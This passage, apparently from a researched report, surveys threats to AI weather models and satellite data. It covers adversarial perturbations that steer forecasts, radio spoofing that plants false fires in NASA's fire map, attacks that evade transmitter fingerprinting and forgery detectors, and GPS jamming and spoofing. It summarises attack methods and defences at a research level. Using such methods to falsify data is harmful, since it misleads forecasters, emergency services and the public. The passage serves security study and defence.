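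*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested older attack methods on a smaller weather model and found that they left another trace. The attacks disturbed the normal similarity between temperatures at neighbouring places and on successive days. Allowing larger changes brought the forecast closer to the attacker's target but also caused more errors elsewhere and made the altered data differ more from the original.

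None of these traces is a working detector, because nobody has measured how many attacks a check for them would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. An attacker who knew about the check could also try to pass it. Deng and colleagues designed their attack to preserve the normal relations between places and days, and it did so better than older methods. The attack was least accurate at producing the chosen forecast under the settings that best preserved these relations, so such a check might at least limit what an attacker could achieve.

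### A fault in the model or in the weather?

Small changes can also have large effects in the real atmosphere. Ueyama and colleagues describe research that used physics-based weather models to look for slight disturbances that might steer a storm. If a physics-based model responded to the altered data as GenCast did, the false forecast would be due to the false data and the sensitivity of the weather. If its forecast did not change, the fault would be in the AI model, and comparing the two forecasts would reveal it.

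No one has tested this attack on a physics-based model. Ueyama and colleagues explain that such models need starting data in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance. Changes that break this balance may die out quickly, and the results would depend on how the researchers prepared the data. As a partial substitute, they took data altered to mislead GenCast and fed it to GraphCast, an AI model with a different design. The attack reduced the forecast rain in examples from India and Brazil, but not sufficiently in one from Japan. Three examples are too few to show how often the attack works on another model, but they suggest that some of its effect is not specific to GenCast.

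### The follow-up on FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an older AI weather model, with full knowledge of the model. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. The attack worked when they altered all 20 of the model's variables, with similar results when they altered only surface temperature. When they restricted the changes to South America, the forecast for the region shifted but did not match their target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information from different places.

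Arif and colleagues call the changes stealthy because they were smaller in total than random noise that barely affects the model. For the regional attack, the total was about a tenth of the noise. But the noise altered all 20 variables everywhere, while the attack altered one variable in about 6% of the grid, so a typical altered value changed about twice as much as under the noise. If FourCastNet standardises temperature in the usual way, the typical change was about 12 kelvin, which a forecaster would probably notice. The experiment shows that a second model responds strongly to calculated changes, but it is weak evidence that such changes could go unnoticed. The results are also only illustrated examples, with no success rate over many dates.

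A false forecast can mislead the software that uses it. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attack on programs that find tropical cyclones in AI forecasts and trace their paths. The attack altered the forecasts so that the software reported tracks the attacker chose, with fewer false alarms than earlier methods. The altered forecasts could also help train a second model to produce false starting data. People often see only the track on a map, so they may not see the odd winds or pressures behind it.

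### Who checks the forecasts?

No weather service appears to have published a direct reply to Imgrund and colleagues. The closest is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper that the technology company Eviden produced for a European Union programme in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) takes part. Two ECMWF employees reviewed it, but it does not state the centre's official position. Mahendran and colleagues write that nobody has observed such attacks on working forecast systems, and that the attacks would require considerable expertise and sustained effort. Mahendran and colleagues still take the risk seriously, partly because false forecasts could make money for traders in energy or farm products, and partly because even the possibility of an attack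 could damage public trust.

In Europe, weather services are largely responsible for checking AI forecasts. The EU's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because national governments are responsible for issuing warnings. Mahendran and colleagues recommend voluntary codes of conduct that would require human oversight and cybersecurity. They also want services to monitor their data for anomalies and hire experts to attack their systems in tests. These measures are milder than the delay Imgrund and colleagues call for, and they seem proportionate while nobody has demonstrated the full attack, from a falsified satellite reading to a false forecast.

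The known incidents also look different from these experiments. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 cyberattack on NOAA that affected four websites and temporarily interrupted satellite image feeds. The attack caused a loss of data, which is easier to notice than a subtle change to the data.

Imgrund and colleagues also suggest comparing AI forecasts with physics-based ones. ECMWF has both kinds of model, so its forecasters could investigate when a hurricane appears in only one model's forecast. But the two models may start from the same observations. If someone falsified those observations and both models responded in the same way, their forecasts would agree and comparing them would not reveal the manipulation.

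## Can false satellite data be stopped before a model uses it?

If a satellite digitally signs its data, recipients can detect later changes, even ones too faint to see. However, many working satellites send unsigned data, and engineers cannot add signing equipment in orbit. Receiving stations can look for signs of a false broadcast, and software can look for traces of forgery in the images, but both checks are less certain than a signature.

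Checks for false data have to come before the model, because even a perfect fire detector will report a fire if someone has forged the heat readings.

### False fires from a working detector

*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) showed how false data could reach FIRMS, NASA's fire map. The researchers considered an attacker near a receiving station who overpowers the satellite's broadcast with a false one. They altered infrared readings from MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, and ran them through fire-detection software. They added fires at random places in one image and removed the real fires from another. In both cases the software worked as designed, marking fires wherever the readings showed enough heat.

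The evidence for the radio part of the attack is weaker. Salkield and colleagues simulated it and left a test on a real receiving dish to future work. A second 2023 study, *Satellite Spoofing from A to Z* by Salkield, Szakály and colleagues, combined real-world experiments with simulations and concluded that an attacker could override nearly all the satellite links it evaluated. Protocols designed to cope well with noise were easier to override, so a link that rarely loses data is not necessarily secure.

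The fire study also found that malformed data could crash NASA's ground-station software, which accepted anything from the antenna without checking it. An attacker could use this flaw to cut off fire data without faking any.

One receiving station can supply data to a large number of people. FIRMS sends fire notifications to users in more than 160 countries, and other organisations build their own services on data from the same satellites. An automated service that forwards each new detection would forward a false one just as quickly.

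Repeated detections, like those that Watch Duty took as confirmation during the Morrill Fire, might not expose the attack, because an attacker who controlled the radio link could falsify them all. A detection by a second satellite, received through a different antenna, would be much stronger evidence. Fires that an attacker hides are harder to guard against because nobody has a reason to look for confirmation.

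### Why many satellites send unsigned data

Terra launched in 1999 and Aqua in 2002. Satellites of that generation had less powerful computers, and strong cryptography was uncommon. NASA also wanted scientists to be able to receive the data directly, and Salkield and colleagues counted 168 receiving stations outside its central archive.

NASA left the broadcast unencrypted because it wanted to share the data, but that does not explain why the data are also unsigned. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, while a signature leaves the data readable and lets people check where they came from.

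The main obstacles to signing satellite data are power and cost. A signature is small, at 512 bytes in one common scheme, but the satellite has to process all of its data to produce one, with electronics that can keep up with the instruments and survive in space. Even JPSS-2, a NOAA weather satellite launched in 2022, sends its data without authentication.

Encryption can also make forgery harder, because an outsider cannot easily produce false data that decrypt correctly. This protection ends once an outsider obtains the key. Salkield and colleagues describe a Korean weather satellite whose outdated cipher let people extract customers' keys, and a newer one whose keys leaked.

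Some communications satellites only relay a signal between two places on the ground, so engineers can add protection at both ends without changing the satellite. An Earth-observation satellite produces the data, so it has to digitally sign them before transmitting them. Because these satellites can stay useful for decades, the team expects important data to keep arriving over unprotected links for the foreseeable future.

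### What a signature proves

To sign an image, a computer first reduces it to a short string of digits called a hash, which changes if even one bit of the image changes. The computer then encodes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can decode the hash and compare it with one calculated from the image they received. An attacker who alters the image can calculate its new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

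A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly these data. Whether the data are true is a separate matter. Crosby and Brenning, in *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, a 2022 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, list six things that a user must be able to trust:

- the time of the image
- the location of the sensor and the scene
- the direction in which the sensor pointed
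- the sensor's view, which must be real and unobstructed
- the device that took the image
- the content of the image and its accompanying information

One proposed defense is a separate device on the satellite that reads the sensor directly. It would have its own clock and motion sensor, and would sign the image together with the time, location and direction before the satellite's main computer could change anything. If the time were not signed, an attacker could pass off last month's image as today's with its original signature intact. Each record would also contain the hash of the previous image, so a user would notice if one went missing.

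No device of this kind can guarantee that nobody has manipulated the scene itself. Crosby and Brenning point out that a satellite operator never controls everything in front of the lens. The device would sign an image of a patterned car roof, a decoy aircraft or a bonfire lit to trigger an alert, and the signature would be valid. It would also sign a wrong position if the position came from false navigation signals.

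Anyone who stole the private key could sign any image, and anyone who tampered with the device before launch could make it sign false data. Crosby and Brenning therefore want an independent organisation to build, inspect and monitor the device, so that users do not have to rely on the satellite's operator alone.

### Signatures added after processing

Raw satellite data need correcting before most people can use them, and any correction invalidates the original signature. *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations* (2022), also from Sandia, offers a partial solution. Suppose a processing company multiplies every pixel value by 10 and then adds a known correction for each pixel. Values of 1, 2 and 3, with corrections of 5, 1 and 7, become 15, 21 and 37. The user subtracts the corrections, divides by 10 and checks the recovered values against the satellite's signature.

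This works only if the user can reverse every step exactly. It fails after lossy compression, which discards detail, and after orthorectification, which reshapes an image to fit a map. Many models use images that have gone through one or both.

Another approach is to record every edit and sign the image again each time. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording provenance, which C2PA (2025) defines as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. The record identifies who signed each version and what changes they declared, but it cannot show that they declared everything. The Sandia paper notes that a dishonest editor could declare a routine correction and also add noise that is hard to notice but makes a classifier fail.

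Some satellite data already come with signatures of this kind. According to ESA, the Copernicus Traceability Service keeps signed records of products from Europe's Sentinel satellites. Anyone can use the service to check whether a file has changed since its creation, and the records can list the earlier products used to make it. Satellogic's *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables* states that the company has signed every delivery of satellite images since September 8, 2025. The company signs the data only after processing, and customers can use the images without checking the signature.

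Capella Space's *Digital signature digest file* describes a simpler service, in which the radar satellite operator supplies hashes with each order. Anyone can calculate a hash, so it is not a signature, despite the file's name. If an intruder replaced both the image and its hash, the false image would pass the check, so the customer needs to obtain the hash by a route the intruder doesn't control.

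A signature added on the ground would not stop the attack on fire data. The false readings would enter through the antenna, uncompromised software would process them, and the operator would then sign the result. Unless the radio link is also protected, the signature would make the false data look more trustworthy.

### Checks at the receiving station

Salkield and colleagues suggest several checks on the ground for satellites that cannot sign their data. The simplest is to compare what different stations received from the same satellite, so that an attacker would have to send false data to all of them. The software behind FIRMS could do this wherever two antennas receive the same pass, by comparing the copies before discarding one.

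Stations can also measure exactly when a signal arrives. The differences in arrival time between stations depend on the transmitter's position, and because the satellite's orbit is predictable, engineers can calculate the differences a genuine signal should produce. A skilled attacker could imitate the right timing, but more precise measurements make this harder.

A third method, fingerprinting, identifies a transmitter by small, distinctive imperfections in its radio signal. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) tested how well this method withstands attack by targeting SatIQ, a system that recognises transmitters on the Iridium communications satellites. SatIQ's neural network converts the start of each message into a fingerprint and compares it with stored examples from the same transmitter. The data set contained 1.7 million messages from 66 satellites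 with 48 transmitters each.

Transmitter fingerprinting has some of the same weaknesses as image models. Researchers calculated interference that raised the error rate to 50% while using far less power than ordinary jamming. They also changed the stored examples step by step until the system accepted the attacker's transmitter as genuine. In a third attack, they removed part of the attacker's fingerprint from false messages, which then passed the check.

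For the interference and the altered examples, the team gave the attacker full knowledge of the neural network. Altering the examples also required access to the system that stored them. The team ran the tests in a laboratory, using a device that imitated the effects of the radio path. They left out a stronger attack, an exact copy of a transmitter's fingerprint, because they considered it too expensive for many attackers, although other researchers had already achieved it in an experiment.

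The study also produced a better defence. To disguise false messages, the team trained two neural networks against each other, one to remove the attacker's fingerprint and the other to tell the result from a genuine message. The second network recognised false and replayed messages with high accuracy, even from a transmitter it had never encountered, and it could learn from a single genuine transmitter.

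That last result matters for Earth observation because earlier systems needed examples from many transmitters, and an operator may have only one or two satellites of a given type. However, the tests used Iridium messages, so it is unclear how well the detector would work on the very different signals that carry satellite images.

Operators also have to decide what a station should do when a fingerprint looks wrong. If the station discards the data, an attacker with a weak transmitter could block genuine fire detections by disturbing the fingerprint. Passing the data on with a warning would avoid this, if the software that receives it does not ignore the warning. Smailes and colleagues advise operators to combine fingerprinting with other countermeasures.

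### Invented scenes and altered pixels

A forger can fake a satellite image without interfering with a satellite. On July 30, 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. In the company's announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) invited users to zoom in on a place and type whatever they wanted to see there. An Axios reporter used the generator to make missile sites appear in Iran and craters appear at an American air base (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

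Google withdrew the feature the next day. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools it added to Google Earth* (2026), the company acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said users had shared screenshots of generated images that appeared to violate its policies, and promised stronger safeguards.

The company also pointed out that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images, and that each image carried a digital watermark that Google's software could detect. Finding the watermark is good evidence that an image came from Google's generator, but an image without it may still be fake, because a forger can use another generator or ordinary editing software. The watermark also helps only if someone checks for it, and an automated system won't do that unless its developers have built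 in the check.

If an image has no signature or watermark, the only evidence of manipulation may be in its pixels. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested how well 20 model architectures could recognise three kinds of manipulation: AI-generated content, small changes to pixels, and adversarial patches. The models included ordinary image classifiers, models trained on Earth-observation data, and vision-language models.

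The hardest task was telling authentic images from those with subtle pixel changes. Generated content and patches were generally easier to recognise, at least when the test images resembled the training images. This is probably because a patch leaves a conspicuous area and a generator leaves unusual textures, while a small perturbation can be fainter than the sensor's noise. Detection got worse when Zaveri and Maiya introduced new variants of the manipulations or images from outside sources.

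Detectors are therefore weakest against the kind of attack that worked best in white-box tests, but a signature check catches faint changes as easily as any other change.

### How well do detectors handle unfamiliar forgeries?

An investigator may also need to know which part of an image is false. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States published a small test for this in August 2026. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 authentic images and 30 altered ones, each with a map of the changed pixels. Ten of the altered images contain a random square from another image, ten contain a pasted object such as a building or a helipad, and ten contain AI-generated content.

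The team placed the objects by hand, in plausible positions, and kept the generated aircraft and buildings to a realistic size. This makes the forgeries more convincing than those in many larger collections, where blurred or warped features reveal the manipulation. Arndt and colleagues report no detector results and recommend the images for testing detectors rather than training them. With only 30 altered images, each one changes a detector's detection rate by more than three percentage points, so the test can reveal only large differences between detectors.

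The images contain only red, green and blue bands because the generator that made them works with three channels. A forger who had to fake all 13 bands of a Sentinel-2 image would need a different tool. Asking a supplier for the complete original file may therefore expose some forgeries, until generators that produce many bands become common.

A larger Oak Ridge collection followed in November. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) assembled 18,410 images and tested how well five detectors distinguished real images from entirely generated ones. The table shows the percentage of images the detectors classified correctly after training on the new collection.

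| Detector | Familiar generators and image sources | New generators | New generators and new image sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 | 89 | 81 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 | 85 | 82 |
| Co-Spy | 95 | 86 | 69 |
| SimLBR | 94 | 85 | 79 |
| UnivFD | 65 | 63 | 70 |

The four best detectors all did worse on forgeries from generators absent from their training data. Co-Spy also labelled 46% of the real images from new sources as fake, perhaps because images from an unfamiliar sensor or processing method can differ from the real images a detector was trained on as much as forgeries do.

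DINOv3-sup was the most accurate detector in the hardest test, correctly identifying 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes. If an agency used it at those rates to screen 10,000 images, 10 of them forged, it would catch about seven forgeries but also flag about 700 genuine images. Only about one in a hundred flagged images would be forged. An analyst could use such a detector to decide which images to examine first, but an automatic system that rejected every flagged image would lose about 7% of the genuine ones.

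Training on more images did not solve the problem. Detectors trained on RSFAKE-1M, an older collection of a million images, scored between 88% and 98% on that collection's own test images. They scored between 47% and 72% on the new collection, where random guessing would give 50%. Arndt and colleagues blame the older collection's poor image quality and lack of variety.

Locating altered pixels was also difficult. A program called TruFor scored 95 out of 100 on one collection after training on similar forgeries, but only 27 on the Oak Ridge images. Training on the Oak Ridge images raised that score to 80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image remained among the hardest to find, probably because they share the lighting and sensor noise of their new surroundings.

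None of these forgeries was designed to evade a particular detector. A forger with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting an image until it passed, so the scores may overstate how well detectors would work against a determined opponent. Zhao, a researcher quoted in ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* (2026), expects methods that look for visual or statistical traces to become less reliable as generated images improve. Zhao wants analysts to combine these methods with records of where the data came from.

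### Detection or provenance?

A detector checks an image's appearance, while a provenance record shows where the image came from, so the two methods can give different results. A signed photograph of a decoy has good provenance but shows a misleading scene. A genuine image from a new satellite may have no provenance record, and a detector may flag it as suspicious.

| Check | What a pass shows | How a false image can still pass |
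|---|---|---|
| Signature made on the satellite | Nobody without the key has changed the data since signing | Someone staged the scene or stole the key |
| Signature made after processing | The file is the one that the operator released | The operator received false data and signed them |
| Signed record of edits | Known editors signed the image and declared their changes | An editor made a change without declaring it |
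| Transmitter fingerprint | The signal resembles those from the genuine satellite | The attacker disguised a transmitter or altered the stored examples |
| Forgery detector | The software found no traces that it recognises | The forger used a new generator or made very faint changes |

Saving an image in another format can invalidate its signature, so a failed check shows that the file has changed, but not that someone meant to deceive. A detector's alert is even weaker grounds for an accusation.

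A missing record means very little at present. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey by a body that sets technical standards for news media, found C2PA records in only 15 of 6,845 images in mid-2026. Rejecting every image without a record would have excluded 99.8% of them, though these were general images, not satellite ones. If a supplier is known to sign every file, however, the customer has a good reason to stop an unsigned delivery before it reaches a model or enters an archive that developers later use for training.

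Salkield and colleagues recommend comparing measurements from several sources when data is unsigned. A second satellite with a separate radio link could reveal a false fire that signatures and image detectors would miss. But the comparison takes time, and there may be no second image from the right day. An insurer checking a drone photograph of a damaged field might find only a satellite image taken a week earlier, when the crop was still standing.

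## What happens when the GPS position is false?

An accurate image can still mislead people if its coordinates or timestamp are wrong. Drones and most satellites in low orbit get their position and time from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. Interference with these systems affected tens of thousands of flights and thousands of ships in 2025 and 2026. A false position could send a drone off course or assign a satellite image to the wrong location, but the documented effects on Earth-observation satellites are mostly lost or degraded signals.

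### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. A receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver's own clock is never exactly right, which makes every distance too long or too short by the same amount. For satellite number i, the measured distance is

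rᵢ = dᵢ + cb,

where dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The true distances depend on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them. The solution gives the correct time as well as the position. An error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival time changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

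Pojani, Tegedor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* that GPS signals are weaker than the background noise by the time they reach the ground. Even a modest transmitter nearby can therefore overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals, leaving the receiver with a poor position or none at all. In spoofing, the transmitter sends false signals, and the receiver calculates a wrong position or time that may look normal.

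A jammed receiver usually gives some warning. Even so, pilots may not know at first whether they face interference or a technical fault, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), a guide from the European Union's aviation safety agency. Software that simply accepts the receiver's output is less able than a pilot to detect a problem, because it may have nothing to compare a spoofed position with.

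### A perfect picture of the wrong place

An adversarial example contains a small change δ to the image. When only the navigation signal is false, δ is zero. The model receives an unaltered image with false coordinates or a false time, so robustness to altered pixels does not help, and a forgery detector has no altered pixels to detect. Checking the signature would not expose the error either, because the signature would still be valid.

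The attacker also needs no knowledge of the model, so the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is irrelevant. The attack depends on the false signal reaching the receiver and the receiver accepting it. The person responsible may have no interest in Earth observation. Frank Backes, chief executive of the radar satellite company Capella Space, told Via Satellite in *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (2024) that people jam GPS to stop drones and that the interference also reaches satellites overhead.

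### A drone that corrects an error it does not have

Suppose a drone is hovering over a field when false GPS signals place it 50 metres east of its true position. The autopilot corrects the apparent error by flying 50 metres west. The camera now photographs the neighbouring field and labels the pictures with the coordinates of the first one. An insurer who ordered a survey of storm damage would receive sharp, genuine photographs of the wrong field.

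Jamming is easier for the drone to detect than a false position, but it can still end the flight. Without a GPS position, the drone has to land, hold itself steady with other sensors or drift with the wind.

Armed forces rely on both effects. Pultarova (2026) reports in *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'* that Russia officially says it is jamming along its western borders to protect itself from Ukrainian drones, and that the warring parties in the Middle East use jamming and spoofing to deflect drone attacks. The best public statistics on interference come from airliners and ships, so they don't show how many civilian drones have gone astray.

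### Seven metres per millisecond

A satellite in low orbit sweeps its view across the ground at about 7 km per second. To place an image on the map, software looks up where the satellite was at the recorded time. If that time is wrong by one millisecond, the image moves along the satellite's track by

7,000 m/s × 0.001 s = 7 m.

The importance of this error depends on the size of the pixels.

| Timing error | Shift on the ground | In 30 cm pixels | In 10 m pixels | In 375 m pixels |
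|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 7 m | 23 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 10 milliseconds | 70 m | 233 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 1 second | 7 km | 23,333 | 700 | 19 |

A timing error of a millisecond makes no practical difference to a fire detection with 375-metre pixels, though an error of a full second could put the fire in another valley. In a detailed image of a town, a millisecond is enough to create false changes, because it shifts the image about 7 metres along the satellite's track. Compared with an older image, a square roof 20 metres wide and lined up with the track would appear to have lost 140 square metres on one side and gained 140 square metres on the other. Every building in the scene would appear to have changed in the same way.

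The change-detection models that Yu and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when images shifted by up to one pixel, but a 23-pixel shift is far outside the tested range.

Image providers can remove much of this error by matching roads, coastlines and other landmarks in a new image to a trusted older one. Analysts can also easily recognise when a whole scene has shifted uniformly. But the correction needs visible landmarks, which are scarce at sea, in some deserts and under cloud, and an urgent alert may go out before anyone has corrected the image. For a drone photograph, a false date may do more harm than a small shift in position. It could reverse the apparent order of two images, so that a cleared forest seems to have grown back.

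### Why satellites are harder to mislead

Gravity makes a satellite's path highly predictable, unlike that of a drone, which can turn at any moment. To check the orbits of the Sentinel satellites, engineers at the European Space Operations Centre once a day fitted a model of each satellite's motion to the positions calculated by its onboard GPS receiver. Martin Serrano, Merz and Siminski estimated the typical error of the result at about half a metre in position and half a millimetre per second in speed. A false position several kilometres from the orbit would stand out against such a model.

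Because its orbit is predictable, a satellite can also estimate its position while crossing a jammed region. At 7 km per second, it crosses 5,000 km in about 12 minutes. A speed error of half a millimetre per second adds roughly 40 centimetres to the position error in that time, if no other forces disturb its motion. Most satellites in low orbit can maintain valid time and position across the affected area, according to RNT Foundation's *Conflict GPS jamming impacting LEO satellites* (2024), although more interference can worsen performance.

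Without GPS, time is harder to maintain than position. A clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains about 0.7 milliseconds in 12 minutes, enough to shift an image by 5 metres. Software can correct a steady drift that engineers have already measured, but not an unexpected one.

*Der Copernicus POD Dienst* lists radar imaging, altimetry and interferometry among the uses that need precise orbits. Altimetry measures the distance from the satellite down to the sea, so any error in the satellite's height becomes an equal error in the measured sea level. Interferometry compares radar images to detect small movements of the ground. Many of these products can wait for a more careful orbit calculation, so a short gap in GPS may do little harm to them, but a satellite that has to aim its camera at a particular town during the next pass needs its position immediately.

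Pultarova reports that Pulsar-0, an experimental satellite 500 km up, detected degraded GPS signals from France to the borders of Pakistan. In the worst areas the signal fell by 30 decibels, a factor of a thousand. Kaz Gunning, a co-founder of the satellite's owner, Xona Space Systems, warned that the loss could hinder imaging satellites trying to photograph a particular region. Xona is building a rival to GPS and benefits commercially from such warnings.

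The satellite operators quoted in Via Satellite described milder effects. Capella had seen interference in both its GPS reception and its radar images but said it could reduce the damage to the images. Maxar, which operates optical satellites, had experienced radio interference with no effect on operations. Differences in equipment may explain part of the contrast. Pojani and colleagues note that antennas pointing down pick up jammers well, while distance from the ground helps protect antennas pointing up towards the navigation satellites.

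A lost signal is not proof of an attack either. Europe's three Swarm satellites lost all GPS signals 166 times in their first two years. Eos' *What Causes GPS Signal Loss on Satellites Like Swarm* describes research linking these losses to sudden natural changes in the electrically charged upper atmosphere, mostly near the magnetic equator.

### When GPS is the measurement

Some satellites use navigation signals to observe the Earth. In radio occultation, a satellite receives a signal that has passed through the atmosphere near the horizon. The atmosphere bends the signal, and scientists use the amount of bending to work out temperature and moisture at different heights for weather forecasts. Other instruments estimate ocean winds and soil moisture from signals that have bounced off the surface.

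GPS interference can remove an observation as well as its coordinates. GPS World's *A Black Hole in Earth science* reports that GPS radio-occultation measurements disappeared from a growing area during 2023. In January, data from the company Spire had a gap around the war zone in Ukraine. By December, the gap covered much of Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Jamming is a likely cause of the missing data, but the operators of navigation satellites can also cause it. To help military users resist jamming, they can shift transmitting power away from the civil signal that Spire's receivers track. If that signal becomes too weak, the quality check rejects the measurement. The map of missing data looks the same in either case.

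A rejected measurement is much less dangerous to a weather forecast than a false one. The forecast has to rely more on other instruments, but it isn't given false evidence of a storm. The damaged data can also be useful. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) describes how interference raises the background noise in reflected-signal measurements, which allows researchers to map the interference from orbit. They still have to distinguish it from harmless anomalies, because a transmitter on the ground may affect only some of the instrument's channels.

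### What aviation has measured

The most detailed figures for 2025 come from countries around the Baltic Sea and appear in *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation organisation. Interference affected 23,438 flights in January 2025 and 41,282 in April. The share of flights affected rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and exceeded 42% in some of the airspace. These totals combine jamming and spoofing.

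The paper separately counts spoofing from one transmitter near Rostov, Russia. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 293 flights reported false positions in a circle around the city. Spoofing may still be common elsewhere. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites an industry group's earlier estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month.

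Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden submitted the evidence for the Baltic. They used measuring stations to trace the signals to several places in Russia, and a board of the UN's telecommunications agency agreed that the source was on Russian territory. In October 2025 the ICAO Assembly formally condemned Russia and, in a separate resolution, North Korea. Russia has denied the accusations, according to Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn*. The attribution is strong because the evidence includes the locations of the transmitters as well as the effects on aircraft.

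The evidence for more recent events is weaker. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again before landing on time. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracking transmitter. Both could be right, and a map of affected aircraft cannot be used to identify who caused the interference because it shows only where receivers had trouble.

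Interference can also come from space. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) examined records from 165 ground stations and found 75 days since 2019 with brief, strong interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada, including 12 days in 2025. Events typically lasted three to five seconds. Stations in Finland, Italy and Greenland lost signal strength at the same moment, and no transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached them all. The researchers compared arrival times at different receivers and traced the interference to Russian early-warning satellites. Most events fell within business hours, which suggests human involvement, but they leave open whether the interference was deliberate.

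### What shipping has measured

Interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first, according to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026). *How GNSS interference harms maritime safety*, GPS World's summary of a Royal Institute of Navigation study, cites news reports linking at least two collisions and groundings to interference in 2025.

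In March 2026, after war broke out between the United States and Iran, about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had trouble with navigation (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026). By August, reports of interference had fallen below their March peak (UKMTO, *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). But traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was then about 90% below its pre-war level, so the number of reports doesn't reliably indicate how strong the interference was.

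In November, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which warns merchant ships of threats, found that interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Gulf. In the same notice, JMIC (2026) blamed Iran for attacks on ships but named no source for the interference. Five days later, Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, attributed the jamming to Iran and put the number of ships affected at up to 1,000 a day. The official notice supports only the claim that interference occurred, though Iran is an obvious suspect.

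### Can a receiver tell a true signal from a false one?

Galileo satellites protect their orbit and clock data with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellites send a code with the data and release the key for checking it a little later. A forger who does not yet have the key cannot calculate the right code for invented data, so a receiver that checks the code can reject the forgery.

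OSNMA authenticates the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A delayed copy of a genuine signal could still carry a valid code and give a false distance. OSNMA also does not protect against jamming, and it covers only Galileo.

Old equipment limits its value further. Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab said in March 2026 that many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal, and that no aircraft's built-in GPS receiver can use any other. Those receivers therefore cannot check a Galileo code.

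A receiver that uses several navigation systems can compare them, and a false GPS position may disagree with a true Galileo one. The comparison fails if the attacker falsifies both positions or jams all the systems. The Baltic measurements in the ICAO paper showed interference in the bands of GPS, Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou, so switching between systems would often not have helped.

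A stronger signal would shrink the area a jammer can disrupt. Xona plans to broadcast signals 100 times stronger than GPS signals, and told Pultarova that existing jammers would then affect only about 5% of the area they disrupt now. This is the company's own forecast for a network it has not yet completed.

A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction a signal comes from. It can then detect a single spoofer, whose signals all arrive from one direction, while genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky. It can also suppress signals from the direction of a jammer. The extra equipment may need more space, power and money than are available for a small drone, and both tasks become harder when there are several transmitters.

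Pojani and colleagues tested a related method with a small satellite at Jammertest 2025, a yearly exercise in Norway where engineers know the position of every test transmitter. They located jammers on the ground from heavily compressed recordings. When they removed the strongest jammer from the data, weaker signals appeared from distant regions already known for interference. The experiment showed that a satellite with little computing power could help find jammers, but it did not show that the satellite's own navigation would keep working. The method assumes that the jammer stays still.

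Satellites can also locate spoofers. In a controlled test described in *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit*, Clements, Ellis and colleagues (2025) used a single pass of one satellite to locate a ground station broadcasting spoofing signals on a frequency that navigation systems do not use. Knowing the location lets authorities warn others or look for the transmitter, but it does not help a drone that has already accepted the false position.

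### Navigating without the signal

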